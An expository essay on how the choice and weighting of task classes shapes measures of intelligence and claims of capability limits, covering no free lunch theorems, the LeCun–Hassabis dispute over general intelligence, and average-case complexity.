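# Restricting measures of intelligence to "reasonable" tasks, and how to choose the restriction

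## Measuring ability over a class of tasks

Psychologists and computer scientists measure general intelligence indirectly, by setting a person or a machine several different tasks, scoring each one, and combining the scores into a single figure. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces modern testing to the French psychologist Alfred Binet, whose 1905 test gave children thirty short tasks close to everyday life, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and counting coins. The same children might have ranked differently on another set of tasks.

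Claims that intelligence has a ceiling also depend on the choice of tasks. If every task that anyone could define is included, such claims tend to be trivial or false. Their defenders therefore speak of "reasonable", "natural" or "real-world" tasks, and the dispute is then about which tasks those are.

### Tasks, scores and weights

A *task* is a problem or environment together with a rule that scores what a *system* (a person, an animal or a program) does in it. The scoring rule is part of the task because changing it can reverse how systems rank. Legg and Hutter remark that if the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

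A *task class* is the set of tasks that a claim or a measure covers. A *task distribution* is a task class with a weight on each task, where the weights sum to one. A *restriction* is any rule that leaves tasks out of the class or gives them less weight. Leaving a task out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

The usual measure of ability is then a weighted average. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, gives the general form. For a class of n tasks it comes to

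$$\text{ability}(s) = w_1 r_1(s) + w_2 r_2(s) + \dots + w_n r_n(s)$$

where s is the system, w₁ the weight on the first task, r₁(s) the system's expected score on that task, and so on up to the last task. The scores are expected values because a system may score differently from one attempt to the next. To get the figure, multiply each expected score by the weight of its task and add up the results.

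Take two invented systems and three tasks, each with scores from 0 to 1.

| | Search puzzles | Persuasion | Coin-flip prediction | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

A is the more able system when the tasks are weighted equally, but B is when persuasion gets most of the weight. A leads by 0.3 on the puzzles and B leads by 0.2 on persuasion, so B leads overall whenever persuasion has more than one and a half times the weight of the puzzles. The two systems tie on the coin flips, so the weight given to those changes the size of the gap but not which system leads.

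Weights can also be implicit. Hernández-Orallo points out that averaging scores makes sense only if they are commensurate, because a task with scores up to 10,000 will swamp one with scores up to 1. If a tester marks persuasion out of 3 and leaves the other two tasks as they are, an "equally weighted" average puts B ahead, in the same proportions as the last column. The choice of problems can have a similar effect. Hernández-Orallo notes that research teams who pick the problems for testing their own method may in effect report its best case.

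Each score in the table is itself an average over a distribution of instances. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats a task such as maze-solving as a set of instances, the individual mazes, which a tester draws with some frequency. A's 0.9 on search puzzles is an average over puzzles, and a system that fails every large puzzle could still score 0.9 on a test made up mostly of small ones. Burden also asks how to judge a chess computer that defeats the world champion but loses to an amateur. Whether it is "good at chess" depends on how much weight the games against amateurs get.

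Testers also can't avoid this choice by running every task. People can combine tasks, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem, and Burden observes that the number of test samples needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Testers therefore have to sample, and their sampling rule determines how much weight each kind of task gets.

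Burden prefers to infer capabilities instead of reporting averages. Capabilities are the underlying traits that explain why a system passes some instances and fails others, such as the size of the largest maze it reliably solves. That size should stay the same when the tester swaps easy mazes for hard ones, whereas a success rate would fall. Hernández-Orallo likewise recommends measuring abilities for general systems and task performance for specialised ones, and *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, gives the same advice. The difference between capabilities and averages is a good reason not to read A's 0.63 as a trait of A. Inferring capabilities helps less with general intelligence, because a single figure for that has to combine maze-solving with persuasion and everything else, which again requires choosing weights. Legg and Hutter call the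 question of how to weight performance in different areas "fundamental", and they raise it about human tests, where different cultures value different abilities, before they turn to machines.

### Limit hypotheses

A *limit hypothesis* is a claim that no system, or no system of a given kind, can exceed a stated level of performance over a task class. In the coin-flip column, for example, every method of guessing has an expected score of 0.5 if the coin is fair and the score is the share of correct guesses. The other half of the guesses are expected to be wrong, and this is *irreducible error*, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available information. "No system beats 0.5" is therefore true over the class that contains only fair coin flips. If the class also includes search puzzles, the claim is false because A scores 0.9 on them.

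A much smaller enlargement of the class would be enough. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count can notice and switch. For example, if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, so a system that learns to guess "two" scores 0.81, while one that keeps guessing "one" scores 0.18. The ceiling of 0.5 existed because the coins were fair, so a class that also includes biased coins does not have it.

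Restricting the class of tasks affects limit hypotheses differently depending on what they cap. Under some of them, no system scores above a given level on any task in the class. Such a hypothesis can become false when tasks are added but never when they are removed, which gives its defenders a reason to narrow the class and its critics a reason to look for more tasks.

Other hypotheses cap the average. In the table, scores on the fair coin cannot exceed 0.5, while scores in the other two columns could in principle reach 1, so under equal weights no system can average more than 0.83. We learn very little from this limit because it depends on the choice of weights. If the coin flips have weight w, the highest possible average is 1 − w/2, so whoever sets w can place the limit anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

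A cap on the worst case states that every system has some task in the class on which it does no better than the stated level. Adding tasks to the class makes this claim easier to satisfy. If the class includes fair coins, every system's lowest score is 0.5 or less, however capable the system is. Without the coins, B's lowest score is 0.6, so a worst-case cap of 0.5 is false. Leaving tasks out can therefore make a cap on the worst case false even when it helps a cap on every task hold, so it matters which kind of cap a person means by "there is a limit".

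Many claims give no numerical limit and say only that no system can do much better than a human over the class of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other humans. He is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, but he plays far worse than modern chess programs, and writing such a program is not especially hard. The claim that no system can do much better than a human on any task in the class is therefore false if the class includes chess. Anyone defending a human-relative limit has to apply it to average performance and give chess little weight, or explain why chess does not belong in the class. Legg and Hutter avoid comparison with humans for another reason. An IQ score measures a person's standing within a group, and a group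 that included machines would contain enormous differences and would change with every advance in technology.

### What "reasonable" can mean

People who call a task class reasonable may mean that a system is likely to meet the tasks, that the tasks are worth solving, or that they are possible to solve. Burden's maze example touches on all three. The distribution may follow how often each kind of maze occurs, or the tester may shift it towards mazes that matter more or that have a solution. The three meanings are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same tasks, but a task can meet one and fail another. Referees often toss coins before football matches, for example, but nobody can predict the result. Designing a vaccine against a new virus is worth a great deal, although few people will ever have to do it.

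A freak case should count for little because it is unlikely. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?". Each "yes" earns the player the note until the thirteenth round, when "yes" gets the player shot. A dim player who has missed the pattern might answer "no" in that round and survive. The dim player does better here than the bright one, but hardly anyone would call him more intelligent, because continuing to say "yes" is the better choice in nearly every game that begins this way. However, how likely a task is depends on the system and where it operates. A program on a trading floor and a robot in a hospital face different tasks, and a system that nobody has built yet may face tasks that no existing system does.

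Deciding which tasks are worth including depends on someone's values. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the scope of tasks they require: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. One definition they discuss, from OpenAI, requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition judges a task's worth by its market value, so it gives no weight to tasks that nobody would pay for.

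Possibility looks like the most objective of these standards, but it can settle a limit hypothesis by definition. If a task counts as possible when some system can get full marks on it, then the hypothesis that scores on every task are capped below full marks is automatically false for the class. A limit on one system's average score could still hold, because no single system need be able to do all the tasks. If a task counts as possible when humans can get full marks on it, then no system can outscore humans on any task in the class, however intelligent it is.

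Legg and Hutter object to a restriction of this kind in a test that W. D. Smith proposed in 2006. Smith admitted only problems in the class P, roughly those that a computer can decide in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Legg and Hutter grant that this may be practical but see no reason to build it into the definition of intelligence. They argue that if a breakthrough let new systems also solve some harder problems, those systems would surely be more intelligent, but Smith's class contains no task that could show the difference.

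### "A wide range of environments"

These issues become pressing when the aim is to measure intelligence in general, for any system. Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarized what they had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They use "agent" to mean a system that acts, and "environment" to mean whatever it acts in and receives rewards from, so an environment is a task. The definition is deliberately broad. They write that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess were changed, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until its engineers intervened.

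Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, accept that a "wide" range of environments needs a definition before anyone can measure ability over it. They want the class to be as large as possible, but include only environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Nobody can describe the excluded environments in a finite way, and most of them would have little structure for an agent to learn. They call the remaining class "the largest reasonable space of environments". It includes coin flips, because the probabilities of a coin are computable even though a typical sequence of flips is not. Because the class is infinite, its environments can't all have equal weight. Legg-Hutter intelligence, the measure they build on this class, gives more weight to the simpler ones.

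Researchers disagree about how much the word "general" should cover. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Prize winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, dismissed the whole concept on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that he was "just plain incorrect". Goldfeder and colleagues report Hassabis's view that the human brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They answer that humans, with finite time, memory and attention, handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, because Hassabis lets these resources grow as much as the tasks require, while Goldfeder and colleagues hold them fixed.

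Fair coins show that a limit on capability can hold over a restricted class of tasks and fail over a wider one, though the case is too simple to tell us much about intelligence. Anyone who claims such a limit also needs a justification for the class, apart from the fact that the limit holds there. Legg and Hutter knew of no cap on computable agents under their own measure, but they wrote that a proof of one would suggest that their definition was "too broad in its scope". They would take the limit as a reason to redraw the class, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could just as easily redraw the class to preserve it.

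## What follows if no task is excluded: the no free lunch theorems

One way to avoid arguing over which tasks are reasonable is to keep every possible task and give each the same weight. A *no free lunch theorem* is a proof that all algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem of a given type counts equally. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, for machine learning, and then he and William Macready proved a version for search. Other researchers have since used the theorems to argue that general intelligence cannot exist.

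### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose a program is trained to recognise handwritten letters from correctly labelled images, and must then label images it has not seen. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) compared learning algorithms only by their errors on unseen cases. He showed that for any two algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, "as many" possible targets on which A has the lower expected error as there are on which B does.

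Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a simpler version. A classification problem consists of a finite set of inputs, a finite set of labels, and a function that gives each input its true label. The learner sees the true labels of some inputs and guesses the rest, and its loss is the share of those guesses that are wrong. If there are k labels and every possible labelling is equally likely, then for every learner

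$$\text{expected loss} = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

which is also the loss from guessing at random.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the counting proof for any number of labels. If there are n inputs and the learner has seen the labels of m of them, each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k labels, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings agree with what the learner has seen. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these labellings, a share of 1/k. This share is the same for every label and does not depend on what the learner saw, so the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones, and any guess is right with probability 1/k.

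With four inputs and the labels 0 and 1, there are 16 possible labellings, from 0000 to 1111. Suppose a learner sees the first three labels and has to guess the fourth. If it sees 000, the labelling is either 0000 or 0001, so either guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other seven triples, so every learner gets the fourth label right in exactly 8 of the 16 labellings.

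Learners do differ in which eight they get right. The table counts the correct guesses of four simple rules.

| Rule for the fourth label | At most one "1" (5 labellings) | At most one "0" (5 labellings) | Two of each (6 labellings) | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "0" | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Always guess "1" | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Guess the commoner of the three seen labels | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
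| Guess the rarer of the three seen labels | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The last two rows are a small version of an example in Wolpert (2020), *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* Scientists often choose between learning algorithms by *cross-validation*: they hold back some of the known labels, check which algorithm predicts them best, and use that one. *Anti-cross-validation* means using the algorithm that predicts them worst. If the candidates are "always 0" and "always 1", cross-validation means guessing the more common label, and anti-cross-validation means guessing the less common one. Over all 16 labellings, the two methods tie. Wolpert sees cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, and finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would not prefer it to anti-cross-validation. But this preference depends on an assumption about which problems occur, and he points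 out that nobody has formalised that assumption.

The theorem proves a limit only on the average score. No learner can average more than 0.5 over the 16 labellings, but on any single labelling some learner scores perfectly, if only because it always guesses the label that happens to be correct for that labelling.

The theorem also depends on the scoring rule. According to the reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Wolpert's result assumes labels without noise, a score that counts misclassifications, and a test on unseen inputs only. Lattimore and Hutter mention an objection by Carroll and Seppi that one kind of mistake may be worse than another. Suppose that "1" marks a disease, and that the penalty is 10 for missing a case and 1 for a false alarm. If all tasks are weighted equally, the average penalty is 0.5 for always guessing "1" and 5 for always guessing "0". The two learners therefore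 score differently, even though the labels are as unpredictable as before.

### Searching for a solution

In a search problem, an algorithm probes inputs one at a time, learning the value of each, to find a good one. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms have the same average performance over all possible functions from inputs to values. They count only probes of new inputs, and their result holds for any performance measure that depends only on the values found, so it does not cover running time. An algorithm that looks for a peak by moving uphill does no better on this average than one that moves downhill.

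The four-input case shows why. Let a searcher probe all four inputs of a labelling, in any order it likes, and write down the labels in the order it finds them. Two different labellings can never produce the same record. As long as the searcher sees the same labels it makes the same choices, so identical records would mean identical labels on every input. There are 16 labellings and 16 possible records, so each searcher produces every record exactly once. Any score computed from the record then has the same average for all searchers, and the same best and worst values too. (Randomised searchers tie as well, because each is a mixture of searchers of this kind.)

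Wolpert and Macready assume finite sets of inputs and values. The assumption matters in theory, since *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that when the inputs are real numbers there are no such theorems, "except for a few extreme cases". But the finite version is the relevant one for digital computers, because, as Wolpert and Macready note, they store numbers in a fixed number of bits, such as 64, so any algorithm they run meets the assumption.

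Now suppose the class contains only the five labellings with at most one "1": 0000, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. A learner that always guesses "0" for the fourth label is right in four of the five cases. No learner can do better, because after 000, the fourth label could be either "0" or "1", and any guess is wrong for one of those two labellings. In the other three, the learner has already seen the "1", so the fourth label must be "0". The restriction raises the best possible average accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, but an error of 0.2 remains unavoidable.

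The same restriction does not help a searcher that has to find the "1". Four of the labellings contain a "1", and a searcher with a fixed order of probes finds it on the first, second, third or fourth probe, depending on the labelling. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5, whatever the order. Adapting the order along the way does not help either, because the searcher sees only zeros until it finds the "1". In the fifth labelling, which has no "1", every searcher probes all four inputs.

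A restriction can therefore help a learner even if it doesn't help a searcher. Anyone who says that the no free lunch theorems "don't apply" to a restricted class needs to specify which theorem and which measure of success they mean.

### Closure under permutation

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found in 2001 that, when all functions in a set have equal weight, all search algorithms perform equally on every measure if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. The five labellings are such a set, because moving the single "1" to another input gives another of the five, and shuffling 0000 changes nothing.

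Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a set that fails the test, made by replacing 0000 with 1100 in the five labellings. The new set is not closed because shuffling 1100 can give 1010, which is missing. A searcher that begins with the first input needs 2.2 probes on average to find a "1", one that leaves the first two inputs until last needs 2.6, and one that probes in random order needs 2.33. Where the search starts therefore matters, although the gain over blind search is small. Igel and Toussaint call a possible gain of this kind a "free appetizer".

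Closed sets are rare. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change how many have each label, so with four inputs, a closed set that contains one labelling with two "1"s must contain all six. The labellings fall into five groups, with zero to four "1"s, and a closed set is any combination of whole groups. That makes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 closed sets among the 65,535 non-empty sets of labellings, about one in 2,100. Igel and Toussaint prove the general formula in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. With eight inputs, it gives roughly one set in 10⁷⁴.

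This count alone would settle little, because people don't choose task classes by drawing functions at random, and the closed sets might happen to be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint raise this worry and answer that real search problems usually have a notion of neighbouring inputs and a limit on how abruptly values change between neighbours. For example, a class of altitude maps might require adjacent squares to differ by less than the highest and lowest squares of the most mountainous map. Shuffling that map's squares so that the highest lands next to the lowest produces a map that breaks the rule, so the class is not closed. A cap on the number of local valleys has the same effect.

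Such a departure is easy to produce. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, compared search methods that differ only in the order of their probes, scoring them by how soon they reached the lowest value on a benchmark. Sroka then built two more benchmarks by adding and subtracting the functions of the first. The methods fell into stable rankings on the new benchmarks, so recombining old test problems can be enough to make some methods outperform others.

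Search algorithms can perform equally well on average even when some functions have more weight than others. Igel and Toussaint proved that this equality holds if and only if functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same weight. For example, suppose 0000 has a weight of 0.6 and the four labellings with a single "1" have a weight of 0.1 each. Always guessing "0" is right 90% of the time, but every search order still takes 2.5 probes on average to find the "1" when there is one.

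Lattimore and Hutter cite the 2001 result on search as showing that some non-uniform weightings also make the loss independent of the algorithm. The condition is stricter for classifiers, for which closure under permutation is not enough, as the five labellings show. In the four-input case, suppose all learners tie whichever three inputs they see. Then any two labellings that differ in a single label must have equal weight, because otherwise a learner could do better by guessing the likelier one. Any labelling can be turned into any other by changing one label at a time, so all 16 weights must be equal.

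So one algorithm can do better than another on average only if the weights are uneven in a way that bears on the task. Almost any uneven weighting will do. Igel and Toussaint note that a distribution picked at random has zero probability of giving all algorithms the same average performance. Nobody believes that real problems are uniformly distributed, but that does not by itself make the theorems irrelevant.

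Wolpert and Macready agree that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but deny that this justifies any particular algorithm. They show that an algorithm's expected performance is the sum of its results on all functions, weighted by each function's probability, which is the same weighted average used to measure ability. An algorithm does well when it succeeds on the functions with most of the weight. Guessing the more common label works better if most of the weight is on the lopsided labellings in the table, and guessing the rarer label works better if most of it is on the evenly split ones, though both weightings are non-uniform. Wolpert and Macready also prove that the algorithms perform equally when averaged over all possible weightings. So a system can beat chance on average only if the weighting is non-uniform, but the theorems give no reason to prefer one non-uniform weighting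 over another. Streeter, as well as Lattimore and Hutter, obtain an advantage for some algorithms by favouring functions with short descriptions, but that preference needs its own defence.

### The argument against general intelligence

The theorems came up in the quarrel between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025. According to The Decoder, LeCun said on the podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough of the tree of possible moves in memory.

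Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that, because of no free lunch, any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. But he claimed that brains could learn anything computable, given enough resources, because brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, roughly equivalent to a computer that can run any program. He also used the chess example to support his own side, arguing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

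LeCun answered in February 2026 in the paper on specialisation he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and Shwartz-Ziv. They deny confusing the two ideas and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they consider far from obvious, real people in their view handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". People feel that their intelligence is general, they write, because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They also say that definitions of AGI that claim true generality "fall prey" to the no free lunch theorem.

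Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A generally intelligent system would do better than chance on average over all possible problems, with no problem favoured over another.
2. By the no free lunch theorems, no system does better than chance on that average.
3. So no system is generally intelligent, and a system that does well on some problems is specialised for them.
4. Humans do well on some problems, so human intelligence is specialised, and building a machine with general intelligence is impossible.

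The mathematics in the second step is sound for classification and search under the conditions already described. The definition in the first step is much harder to accept. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for a thousand years. If every possible sequence of colours has equal weight, the sky is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. A system that did badly because it expected blue would fail a test that hardly anyone has in mind when they call a person or a program intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure also does not weight tasks equally, so a tie under equal weights implies nothing about scores on it.

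Limiting the class to computable problems, as Hassabis does, would not be enough by itself. All 16 labellings are computable, since a program can list the four labels, and the same is true of any function on a finite set of inputs. The measure therefore has to give some labellings more weight than others.

Hassabis's own claim is compatible with the theorem because the theorem concerns only labels that the learner has not seen, and with enough data there are none left. A program that stores all four labels has "learned" any of the 16 labellings, so a large enough lookup table would pass his test on every finite problem. Being able to run any program is also different from finding the right one after a few examples, which is the hard part of learning. His point about chess and aircraft is better evidence of generality, because nobody has seen a complete table of possible aircraft and how well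 each one flies. But it is evidence only about problems that people found worth solving, so LeCun can accept it without conceding anything about all possible problems.

A system that beats chance on some problems is specialised, but only in a very weak sense. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues along these lines that any claim of general learning presupposes a task distribution, and that the claim is no longer universal once the distribution is fixed. That is correct, but a system can be specialised relative to all possible functions and still outperform every human at every task anyone will ever face.

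Goldfeder and colleagues need a stronger sense of the word, because they conclude that specialists will beat generalists. They cite no free lunch to support their expectation that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will be worse at proteins than a protein specialist. The table has a counterexample. "Always 0" is a specialist in labellings with few "1"s, and "always 1" is a specialist in labellings with few "0"s. The rule that guesses the more common label matches each specialist on that specialist's labellings, scoring 4 out of 5, which is the best possible score. Its losses come on the six evenly split labellings, where it is always wrong. The theorem requires a generalist to lose somewhere, but it allows all of those losses to fall on problems outside both specialities.

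Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. This argument is separate from no free lunch, and it assumes that the system has to divide its energy among the tasks in advance. A person who can learn any of a thousand trades doesn't train for all of them, only for the one that comes up. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the system, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

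It is true that a brain can represent only a tiny sliver of all possible functions. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms. Storing one arbitrary way of sorting those images into two kinds takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 10³⁰, far more than all the storage people have ever built. Nearly all ways of sorting the images have no description much shorter than the full list, so no brain or computer can represent them. Even a superintelligence the size of a planet could handle only a sliver. Since the fraction of possible functions that a system can represent is close to zero for every physical system, it is a poor way to tell a general system from a narrow one.

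The usual reply is that nobody encounters the missing functions in practice. *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, says that the real universe is a special case, far more ordered than one with randomly arranged atoms. The reply is surely right about an arbitrary sorting of the 2¹⁰⁰ images, since nobody could even write that task down.

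It is less clearly right for every problem on which intelligence gives no advantage. A thief guessing a randomly chosen four-digit PIN faces a larger version of the five labellings, with 10,000 inputs and a single "1" among them. The set of possible labellings is closed under permutation, so every order of guessing takes 5,000.5 attempts on average if the lock allows unlimited tries. People meet this problem because they design locks to create it. When owners choose their own PINs, many pick birthdays, so the weights become uneven and a thief who knows this does better than chance. A clever thief might also watch the owner type the PIN, but the theorem's definition of search doesn't include this. The reply therefore has to be that such problems are a small part of what people care about, which is a judgement about weights.

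Arbital adds that the argument proves too much. Human intelligence works in the real world, and a brain is a physical system, so no theorem can rule out a machine that works at least as well. If humans fall short of "general intelligence" in the sense used in the first step, a machine doesn't need it either to do whatever humans do. The human example gives only a lower bound on what machines could achieve. The no free lunch theorems don't set an upper bound, because performance averaged over all possible problems is the same for a human, a machine and a coin flip.

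## Computational limits that depend on which problems are drawn

Unlike the no free lunch theorems, computational complexity theory accounts for running time. Some of its limits hold under one distribution of inputs but fail under another, even when both distributions cover the same inputs.

### Worst-case and average-case difficulty

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length of its input. The *worst-case* time at length n is the number of steps on the slowest input of that length. The *average-case* time is the average number of steps over all inputs of that length, weighted by how likely each input is.

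Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on every string of n bits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. At n = 20, the slow input takes 1,048,576 steps. If all inputs are equally likely, the slow input adds about one step to the average, bringing it to about 21. If the slow input has a probability of 1/400, the average is about 2,600. Whether the algorithm averages fewer than 100 steps therefore depends on how likely the slow input is.

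Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, is a similar case. Its running time on n items grows like n log n on average if every initial order is equally likely, but like n² in the worst case. Li and Vitanyi (1992) point out in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that the worst case typically occurs when the list is already sorted or nearly sorted, and that such lists are very common in practice. The seemingly neutral choice of equal weights therefore gives almost no weight to lists that programs often have to sort.

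The choice of distribution matters even more for NP-complete problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For example, checking that a timetable has no clashes is quick, even if finding such a timetable is not. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), though nobody has proved it. But this would limit only the worst case, by ruling out algorithms that are fast on every input. Researchers responded by looking for algorithms that are fast on typical inputs, and had some early successes, such as Karp's method for planning a salesman's route between points on a plane (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008, *Average-Case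 Complexity*).

### Levin's admissible distributions

Levin's *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986) set out a general theory of which problems are hard on average. The theory needs a definition of "fast on average", and the plain average is a poor one because it can change too much from one kind of computer to another. Bogdanov and Trevisan consider a change of computer that squares every running time. In the example above, the slow input would then take 2²ⁿ steps, and at n = 20 the average under equal weights would jump from 21 to over a million, although every other input would take only 400 steps. The median, by contrast, can give slow inputs too little weight, since an algorithm can take exponential time on 30% of its inputs without affecting it.

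Levin's definition allows slow inputs as long as the slower ones are rarer. In the form that Bogdanov and Trevisan give, an algorithm is fast on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant c > 0 such that, for every number of steps T,

$$\Pr[\text{time} > T] \le \frac{p(n)}{T^{c}}$$

With equal weights, the example meets this condition before and after squaring, because the slow input has a probability of only 1/2ⁿ. If its probability is 1/n² (1/400 when n = 20), the algorithm fails the condition, because the slow input is far too common for the time it takes.

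Levin also had to restrict the distributions, and he admitted only those for which a program can compute, in polynomial time, the total probability of all inputs up to and including a given one in a fixed order. The uniform distribution and many other familiar ones meet this condition. Its purpose is to allow short codes for likely inputs, so that inputs from any admitted distribution look almost uniformly random once encoded. Levin could then reduce every NP problem, under every admitted distribution, to a single problem with random inputs.

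That problem is Tiling, in which the solver gets a set of permitted square tiles with a letter at each corner and a randomly drawn row of matching tiles. The solver has to extend the row to a full square so that the letters match wherever tiles meet. If any algorithm solves Tiling fast on average, every NP problem has an algorithm that is fast on average under each admitted distribution.

In *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity*, Goldreich doubts that Levin's class covers all natural distributions. He, Ben-David, Chor and Luby had proposed a wider class, which includes any distribution that an efficient randomised program can sample from. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random, shows the difference. Producing the string is easy, but computing its probability may require finding out which seeds lead to it. Goldreich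 argues for the wider class because the problems we need to solve in real life presumably come from some efficient process. Impagliazzo and Levin later showed that the theory still holds for this class, so a fast-on-average algorithm for Tiling would also help with problems drawn from any samplable distribution.

Goldreich's argument is a good example of justifying a task class independently, because it rests on where problems come from, not how hard they are. Levin makes a related point by comparing such problems to "fair games" between suppliers of questions and suppliers of answers with similar computing power.

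Even so, the restriction may remove the limit altogether. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution, and Bogdanov and Trevisan review results showing that several natural ways of proving it can't work. NP-complete problems might therefore have no algorithm that is fast in the worst case, even though efficient processes produce hard instances only rarely. Cryptographers assume otherwise when they rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random outputs. If these functions exist, anyone could use them to generate hard problems efficiently. Bogdanov and Trevisan add that the theory has established little about cases in which both the problem and its distribution are natural.

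### A distribution that restores the worst case

Li and Vitanyi proved that if inputs are drawn from the universal prior, the average running time of any algorithm that halts on every input equals its worst-case running time up to a constant factor. This prior, which they call the universal distribution, gives an input x a weight of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, where K(x) is the input's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

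The proof depends on the fact that the worst input of each length has a short description, namely "the first input of length n on which this algorithm takes longest". A program can find this input by running the algorithm on every input of length n and comparing the times. The program needs only n, so the input it finds is simple in Kolmogorov's sense even if it looks random.

To turn this into a bound, Li and Vitanyi define a second distribution that moves all the weight on inputs of length n to the slowest of them. The universal distribution has the property that it gives each input at least 1/c of the weight that this second distribution does, where c is the same for every n. The slowest input therefore has at least a share of 1/c of the total weight at its length, and

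$$\text{average time}(n) \ge \frac{\text{worst-case time}(n)}{c}$$

If c were 400 in the first example, the average would be at least 2,600 steps at n = 20 and 2.7 billion at n = 40. Under the universal distribution, quicksort's average time grows like n², and every NP-complete problem is hard on average unless P = NP.

Bogdanov and Trevisan use the same idea for wrong answers. Suppose a fast algorithm for a yes-or-no problem errs with probability at most 1/n³ on inputs of length n drawn from the universal distribution. The first input it gets wrong at each length has a short description, so its probability is well above 1/n³ once n is large. The algorithm can make only finitely many mistakes, so a programmer could store the correct answers for those inputs in a list.

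The constant c roughly doubles with every bit needed to describe the second distribution, so if the description takes 100 bits, c is about 10³⁰. The theorem would then guarantee nothing useful about the example at n = 20, where even the slowest input takes only about a million steps. It describes how difficulty grows as inputs get longer.

Li and Vitanyi also argue that the universal distribution is a sensible choice when we know only that some algorithm generates the inputs. An input drawn from a simple computable distribution is likely to have a universal weight close to its true probability. However, the uniform distribution is also simple and computable, and Quicksort is fast under it. The uniform and universal distributions roughly agree on typical lists, and Quicksort's average time differs between them because of untypical lists, which the uniform distribution almost never produces.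 Agreement on typical inputs is therefore weak evidence that slow inputs will turn up. Bogdanov and Trevisan instead conclude from the theorem that a theory of average-case difficulty has to exclude some distributions, because otherwise it becomes a theory of the worst case.

The proof also suggests why the result might not hold for samplable distributions. The slowest input has a short description, but using it to produce the input means running the algorithm on all 2ⁿ inputs, which takes too long for any efficient process. An efficient process may never produce that input unless there is a quicker way, as there is for Quicksort's sorted lists.

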